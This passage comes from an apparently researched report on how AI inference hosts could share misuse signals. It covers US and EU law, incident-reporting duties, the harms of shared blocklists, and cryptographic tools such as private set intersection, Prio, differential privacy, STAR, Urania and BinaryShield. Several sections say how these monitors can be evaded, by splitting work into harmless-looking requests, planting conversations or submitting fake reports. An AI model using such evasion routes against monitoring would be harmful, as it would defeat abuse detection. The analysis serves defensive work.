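The protection keeps expiring. Congress let the law lapse on September 30, 2025 and revived it on November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current stopgap ends on December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend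 the law to 2035. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal that lacks limits on government pressure over online speech.

Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange cyber intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that existing members had not changed their habits much, but that uncertainty about the law may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Inference hosts would mostly be new participants. Daniel also thinks the law's definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but would benefit from an update on distillation. The definitions clearly cover an attacker's domain, but it is less obvious that they cover a pattern of accounts that all ask a model to explain its reasoning.

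Privacy law limits the details companies can share. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an IP address or a payment record can be personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing it. Network security and fraud prevention can provide that basis, but only for data necessary for the purpose. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts some providers from disclosing the content of customers' messages, but lets them share account records more freely with other companies than with the government. It is unclear how far the act applies to AI prompts.

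These rules make no general exception for open-weight models either. A developer that only publishes weights has no user records to disclose, so in practice the burden falls on hosts, routers and cloud companies. They could reduce that burden with cryptographic protocols that reveal only matches or totals.

### Duties to report incidents

The sharing described so far is voluntary, but the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Both laws identify the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

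| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What the developer must report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes injury or death |
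| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Open-weight developers | Covered if the model poses systemic risk | Covered on the same terms as others |

The EU law excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law's duty to report also applies to developers who don't sign.

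Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. Many smaller open-weight models fall below both.

Some developers can report less than others under the same duties, because a developer can report only what it knows about. An API provider can search its own records after an attack. For developers without such records, the code suggests sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, which contain only what someone else has found. Neither duty normally applies to a company that just hosts another developer's model, although in Europe a company that retrains a model extensively can become responsible for the new version.

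Most misuse is also too small to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dating-app operation reached at least 25,000 people but fell far short of both thresholds.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. Its members would benefit from narrow reporting duties, but the warning is plausible, since a company that shares an early suspicion may not want to defend it before a regulator. If exchange is only voluntary, though, the public learns only what companies choose to publish. SB 53 adds a little to this by requiring an annual anonymised summary of reported incidents from 2027.

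### The case against shared blocklists

If companies shared lists of people to refuse, a mistake by one could shut an innocent customer out of all of them. In 2020, the legal scholar evelyn douek raised a similar concern about social media companies that pool hashes of terrorist content, and called such arrangements "content cartels". Users can't easily see what is in a shared database, and they deal only with the company that removed their post, not the one that supplied the hash.

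Suppose Anthropic had automatically shared its bans from the first half of 2026 with the other five members of the Forum, and each had banned the same people. The 42,000 bans that Anthropic later overturned could have led to as many as 210,000 more at the other companies. Anthropic's reversals would not have restored those accounts unless the corrections also reached the other companies.

Sharing can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. If one company wrongly lists a payment card and two others ban the card's owner because of the list, a fourth may count this as three separate warnings. If the warnings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 20, together they would multiply the odds of misuse by 8,000. Since only one company examined any evidence, the fourth should multiply the odds by only 20.

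Even careful systems make mistakes that are hard to undo. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared the father, but Google did not restore the account. A classifier, rather than a shared list, had flagged the picture. If Google had added the picture to such a list, other companies might have punished the father too.

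To address these problems, each entry could record who added it and on what kind of evidence, and expire unless someone renews it. Expiry matters particularly for IP addresses because they change hands. A recipient could treat an entry as a reason to examine an account rather than ban it. Appeals could be modeled on credit reporting in the US, where people can see their files and dispute errors, and the agency generally has to investigate within 30 days.

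Appeals are harder to design when a ban is for misuse, because a criminal could use one to find out which signal led to the ban. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence and give the customer only a general explanation. The Forum's brief limits how members can use shared information but mentions no way for a customer to dispute that information.

Someone banned by every API provider can still run an open-weight model, so bans do less harm to people banned by mistake but also prevent less misuse. If inference hosts also joined a shared blocklist, criminals would find it harder to switch services, but so would innocent people on the list.

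## Counting and matching signals without revealing conversations

Suppose five inference hosts serve the same open-weight model, and each has noticed a few odd accounts. None has enough evidence to tell whether they all face the same operation. The hosts compete with one another, and privacy law limits what they can share. Cryptographers have developed tools that hosts can use to check whether two of them have banned the same payment card, or to count the accounts across all five that match a pattern, without exchanging full customer records.

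### Matching two lists

Two hosts could start by checking whether their banned accounts used any of the same network addresses. Exchanging hashes of the addresses wouldn't keep them secret. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the traditional kind, so either host could hash them all and look up the ones on the other's list. Private set intersection avoids this because each host also applies a secret number that the other never learns. A common version works like this:

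1. The hosts agree on a large prime number *p* and on a rule that turns each address into a number *h*.
2. Host A chooses a secret number *a*. It raises each *h* to the power *a*, keeps only the remainder after dividing by *p*, and sends the remainders to Host B.
3. Host B raises each of these to its own secret power *b*, again keeps the remainders, and returns them. It also sends A its own addresses, raised only to the power *b*.
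4. Host A raises B's numbers to the power *a*. An address on both lists has now gone through both powers, and the order makes no difference, so A finds the same number twice.

For example, suppose *p* is 23, an address becomes *h* = 4, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. A sends 18, which B turns into 3. B sends 12, which A also turns into 3. Real systems use far larger numbers, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the address from the numbers exchanged.

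*Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) describes a version of private set intersection in which only one side learns the matches. It finds only exact matches and reveals the size of the lists. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposed a similar protocol for public health that can reveal either which items match or only how many. Two hosts could therefore count the matches first, and identify the matching accounts only if there were enough to justify it.

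No third company is involved, but the hosts have to trust each other to enter genuine records. A host could find out whether a particular business was its rival's customer by adding that business's address to its own list and checking for a match. The basic protocol also doesn't protect the matches themselves, as *DP-PSI* (2022) notes.

Private set intersection also suits two hosts better than five. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) studies a version in which the parties learn only which items all of them hold, so an address that only three of the five hosts had banned would not appear. The hosts could compare their lists in pairs, but that would take ten comparisons and reveal which hosts have customers in common.

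### Adding up counts

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of many parties' numbers without revealing any single party's number. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that does this with a small group of servers. Suppose each of five hosts counts its accounts that match an agreed pattern, such as a fixed instruction attached to every request. If the counts are 4, 0, 7, 2 and 1, the system reveals only the total, 14.

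Each host splits its count into two random shares that add up to the count, ignoring hundreds. Host 1, with a count of 4, picks 61 at random and pairs it with 43, because 61 + 43 = 104, which is 4 without the hundred. Each host then sends one share to each of two servers run by different organisations.

| Host | Count | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 61 | 43 |
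| 2 | 0 | 28 | 72 |
| 3 | 7 | 95 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 62 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 85 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 14 | 40 | 74 |

Server A publishes 40 and server B publishes 74. These add up to 114, or 14 after dropping the hundreds. The shares each server holds don't reveal any host's count, because each share on its own is a random number.

The counts stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are. Prio also makes each participant prove that its number lies within an allowed range, without revealing the number. Computation is hardly an obstacle. In a test with 434 yes-or-no questions, Prio's servers processed each submission in under two milliseconds on average.

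The total doesn't show where the accounts are, but each host still has its own list. Host 5 gains the most. It had one odd account and no particular reason to worry about it, and now it knows there are 13 more elsewhere.

With only five participants, an exact total can still reveal private information. If four hosts pooled their counts, they could subtract the sum from 14 to get the fifth host's count. And if only one customer could match the pattern, a total of 1 would confirm that the customer was using one of the five hosts.

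### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can infer about that record.

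Prio adds no noise itself, but its operators can. In the example, a record is one account, and each account adds at most 1 to the total. To achieve ε = 0.5 with δ = 0, the servers add a random number *z* from a Laplace distribution of scale 1 / 0.5 = 2, which has the density

*f*(*z*) = ¼ exp(−|*z*| / 2).

The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. If no accounts matched, noise alone would produce a total of 14 or more about once in 2,200 counts and a total of 3 or more about once in nine, so 14 stands out from the noise but 3 doesn't.

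Suppose the hosts agree to investigate whenever the published total is at least 7.

| True total | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 14 | 98.5% |

The first two rows differ by one dangerous user, who raises the chance of an investigation by a factor of 1.65, or exp(0.5), the most the inequality allows. Differential privacy can't protect each innocent account and also expose a single guilty one, because the calculation treats both the same. It is suited to detecting large coordinated operations, but the hosts would need a single-session monitor to have much chance of catching someone who acts alone.

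A total can also stand out from the noise without being suspicious. Fourteen accounts that send the same instruction may belong to students in one programming class, so the hosts would still have to look at the accounts.

Repeated counts weaken the protection. If the hosts counted the same accounts every week for a year at ε = 0.5, the combined ε could reach 26, which is almost no protection. They would also get more false alarms. If they checked 1,000 patterns that no account matched, about 15 would still reach a count of 7. The guarantee covers one account, so it is weaker for a person with accounts at three of the hosts.

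The servers also need to keep the noise secret from each other. If server A added all of it, A could subtract it and learn the exact total. Each server could add its own noise instead, but the combined standard deviation would rise to 4.

### Revealing only what several hosts report

Secure aggregation can count only patterns that the hosts have agreed on in advance. With threshold reporting, a host can submit something the others have never heard of, and the item stays hidden until enough hosts have submitted it. Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021), in *STAR*, designed such a system, mainly at the browser company Brave. If the hosts used it to report suspicious domains with a threshold of three, it would work as follows:

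1. Each host sends a disguised version of the domain to a randomness server, which returns a random-looking string without learning the domain. Hosts that send the same domain get the same string.
2. From the string, the host derives an encryption key, a mathematical curve that encodes the key, and a tag.
3. The host sends an aggregation server the encrypted domain, one random point on the curve, and the tag.
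4. The aggregation server groups the reports by tag. Once it has three points from one group, it can reconstruct the curve, recover the key and decrypt the domain.

For a threshold of three, the curve is a parabola. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two reports reveal nothing about the key, but a third point determines the parabola and therefore the key. If Hosts 1, 3 and 4 report the same domain, the server learns it, while a domain reported only by Host 5 stays encrypted. Each host should submit each item only once, or a single host with three matching accounts could reach the threshold alone.

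The server learns which encrypted reports match, even when the number of matches is below the threshold. It could also guess a domain, ask the randomness server for the corresponding string, and recognise the tag. To limit this, the randomness server changes its key before the hosts send their reports. The hosts therefore have to trust that the two servers don't work together.

Davidson and colleagues suggest passing reports through a proxy that removes the sender's identity, but they note that someone looking for a fraudulent network of machines would want to keep that identity. The hosts probably would too, because they need to know whom to contact about a match. Processing a million reports took about 20 seconds in the researchers' test.

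### Comparing text on protected hardware

Most signs of misuse are harder to reduce to a number or a domain. The hosts could instead send encrypted conversations to a program inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that private inference services use. Before sending anything, each host would use remote attestation to check that the environment was running the program they had all approved. The program could cluster the conversations from all five hosts, release only clusters with accounts from at least three hosts, and delete everything else.

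This is the most flexible option, since the program could run a stateful monitor or a language model. It also requires the most trust, because the hosts would depend on the hardware's maker, on whoever checked the program, and on nobody finding a flaw in the hardware or the program. Davidson and colleagues rejected trusted hardware in 2021 as usually too expensive and potentially vulnerable to attack. Cost is a weaker objection now that companies run AI services on such hardware, but a flaw could still expose the conversations of all five hosts' customers at once.

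| Tool | What the hosts learn | What else may leak | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Which items two hosts share, or how many | The size of each list | Each other, to enter genuine records |
| Secure aggregation | A total | Whatever someone can infer from the total | One server for privacy, all servers for a correct total |
| Threshold reporting | Items that enough hosts report | Which hidden reports match | Two servers not to work together |
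| Protected hardware | Whatever the approved program releases | Potentially everything, if the hardware or program has a flaw | The hardware's maker and the program's reviewers |

### Urania and its successors

Researchers at Google designed Urania to summarise conversations with a chatbot much as Clio does, but with differential privacy. Clio relies partly on a minimum cluster size, which an attacker can reach by planting conversations. Urania adds noise at several points instead:

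1. It turns each conversation into an embedding and finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords in each cluster.
5. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

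Even if the model in the third step picked a keyword that pointed to one person, the noise would limit how much that choice could affect the published summary. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following instructions to leave out private details, whereas Clio's protection partly does.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio Urania kept. The total ε in the table is the sum of the amounts they allotted to clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

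| Researchers' label | Total ε | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 148, and that setting reduced the number of topic clusters from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Small topics seem the most likely to be excluded, and an unusual kind of misuse would often be a small topic.

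Other results were more encouraging. A language model that compared individual summaries preferred Urania's to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because the keywords kept Urania's focused. But when the model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so it was choosing between poor summaries. Urania was also much more resistant to the planted conversations that Annamalai and colleagues used to extract private details from Clio, although its protection weakened as ε increased.

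Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. The study still produced roughly 800 clusters, with titles such as "Personalized Birthday and Greeting Cards with Text".

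Random sampling can help achieve such a low figure, because nobody can be sure that a given conversation was sampled. For example, if each conversation has a 1% chance of selection, an ε of 1.6 within the sample becomes about 0.04 overall. The study also had a lot of data and looked for common uses. But the noise still ruled out precise comparisons of how complex people's language was, and the researchers dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

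The study is good evidence that differential privacy can work on real AI conversations at scale. The researchers weren't looking for misuse, so the study doesn't show that the method finds it. Liu and colleagues mention detecting safety policy violations as a possible use, but their privacy guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user has written.

In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), analysts first write down the questions they want to answer. A model then works out which features of a conversation matter, builds a tree of categories for each, and assigns every conversation to a category. The system publishes an artificial table with approximately the same statistics as the real one. At ε = 1, an AI agent that could see only this output correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a public set of chats, compared with 6% when it used Urania's summaries.

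The gap partly reflects the test, since the researchers built SHIP to answer predefined questions and Urania to explore data without them. SHIP's accuracy also fell to 53% at ε = 5, although weaker privacy should, if anything, improve it, so differences of a few points probably mean little. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, a September 2026 proposal, also uses a Urania-style method for comparison.

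When the researchers used SHIP to find the order in which people moved between topics, it failed to recover the longer sequences even at ε = 10. Each long sequence was rare, although the topics in it were common. Misuse through task decomposition also combines ordinary parts in an unusual way, so a system like SHIP would probably not reveal it.

### Matching reworded text

Private set intersection and threshold reporting both need exact matches, so they work for a domain but fail if someone rewords a prompt. To match reworded text, hosts have to compare something that preserves its meaning, and that can reveal the meaning. The work on record linkage addresses this by combining private set intersection with hashes that tend to be the same for similar records. Two hosts using this method would also learn about some pairs of records that are only similar.

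*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) tests fingerprints that Microsoft's separate AI services could exchange when one of them flags a prompt. To make a fingerprint, BinaryShield removes names and other personal details from the prompt and turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. It then replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0, and flips some of these bits at random. Another service compares the fingerprint with its own by counting how many bits differ.

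BinaryShield flips each bit of a fingerprint with probability 1 / (exp(α) + 1), where α is the privacy setting. At α = 2 this is about 12%, or roughly 92 of the 768 bits. Unrelated fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, so similar prompts are still easy to recognise. On paraphrased attacks, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older method. In a collection of 100,000 prompts, its top match was correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings.

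The privacy guarantee at α = 2 applies to each bit separately, so it is much weaker for all 768 bits together. The worst-case ε is then 768 × 2, or 1,536, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. At α = 0.1, BinaryShield's top match was never correct, yet the worst-case ε would still be about 77.

The fingerprints discard most of the embedding, so they may be harder to reverse in practice than these figures imply. But other researchers have reconstructed text from full embeddings, and Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could do the same with their fingerprints. Until someone tests this, hosts should treat the fingerprints as sensitive data. Sharing them may be acceptable between two services of the same company, but it is much harder to justify between competitors.

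GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the test, so prompts rewritten in other ways may be harder to match. BinaryShield also starts from prompts that a monitor has flagged. If an operation divides its work into harmless-looking requests, the monitor may not flag any of them, which would leave nothing to send.

### False reports and missing participants

Keeping each host's number secret also makes mistakes and lies harder to detect. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's system rejects a number outside the allowed range but can't detect a false one within it. If the true total is 1 and Host 2 reports 10 instead of 0, the reported total becomes 11, and all five hosts start investigating customers who have done nothing wrong.

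The hosts could limit each report to 5. The false report would then raise the total only to 6, below the level for an investigation. The real operation with 14 accounts would still count as 12, because only Host 3, with seven accounts, exceeds the limit. But a host with 200 matching accounts would also report only 5, so the published total would greatly understate a large operation.

An outsider can distort the count without controlling a host, by opening accounts that imitate a legitimate tool so that its ordinary users look like part of a campaign. In threshold reporting, fake participants can also expose a secret. If the threshold is three, two dishonest hosts that suspect a third has reported a certain domain can submit that domain themselves and see whether the server reveals it. Davidson and colleagues state that they don't try to prevent fake participants, which they consider unavoidable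 in any system of this kind. Five known companies can at least sign a contract and let an auditor inspect suspicious reports, which isn't possible with millions of anonymous users.

People who run a model on their own machines have no reason to take part. Developers of software for running models could build in threshold reporting, but users could switch it off or choose other software. Those who left it on would mostly be people with nothing to hide, so their reports could help estimate ordinary use but would provide very little information about misuse.

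Hosts also have little commercial reason to look for misuse. A host that never looks for a pattern will report zero, and nobody can distinguish that report from one by a host that looked and found nothing. A total of 14 therefore means at least 14 accounts, if the reports are honest and the noise is small, but a low total may only mean that few hosts looked.

### Deployed and proposed systems

Companies already use several of these tools, but mostly to study how people use their products. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh noted in 2017 that Apple and Google were collecting statistics from devices that randomly altered their answers. The two companies later used a version of Prio to gather statistics from Covid-19 exposure apps. Davidson and colleagues said in 2021 that STAR was already in large-scale use. For AI conversations, Google used Urania in practice in its image study, while Chen and colleagues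 tested SHIP on public and artificial data. They also describe a 2025 Google system that summarises conversations on protected hardware and adds differential privacy.

The arrangement between five competing hosts is hypothetical. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, lists privacy-preserving incident sharing among the mechanisms that could help AI companies, and suggests a dedicated organisation to coordinate it. Such an organisation could run one of the two servers that secure aggregation needs, and a university or charity could run the other. Private set intersection on domains and payment cards would be a sensible first trial, because the hosts already hold those records and wouldn't have to store any conversations.

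### Apple's abandoned photo-matching plan

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that combined private set intersection with threshold reporting. Before uploading photos to iCloud, an iPhone would compare them with a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. The system would hide the result from both the phone and its owner. Apple would be able to decrypt information about the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would then review the matches before reporting anyone.

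Critics argued that even if the cryptography worked, the system could search for any image on the list, and a government might order Apple to add pictures of a protest or a banned flag. Phone owners couldn't check what was on the list because it was unreadable. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to include only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

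The objection also applies to AI hosts. A protocol that counts accounts using a criminal group's fixed prompt could also count accounts asking how to organise a strike, and the published total would look just as anonymous. A government could use that total without knowing who had asked, and could then order the hosts with matching accounts to identify the account holders. Anthropic's 2024 search for conversations even loosely related to politics shows that a company can have a plausible safety reason for choosing a political subject.

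Apple's plan was more intrusive in one respect, because it ran the search on people's own phones. Hosts already process their customers' text on their own servers, so counting matches there adds less surveillance than installing a reporting tool on a private machine. The hosts could also have an outside body approve each pattern before anyone searched for it, publish its category, and let it expire after a few months. Customers would still have to trust that body, since publishing the exact patterns would help criminals avoid detection.
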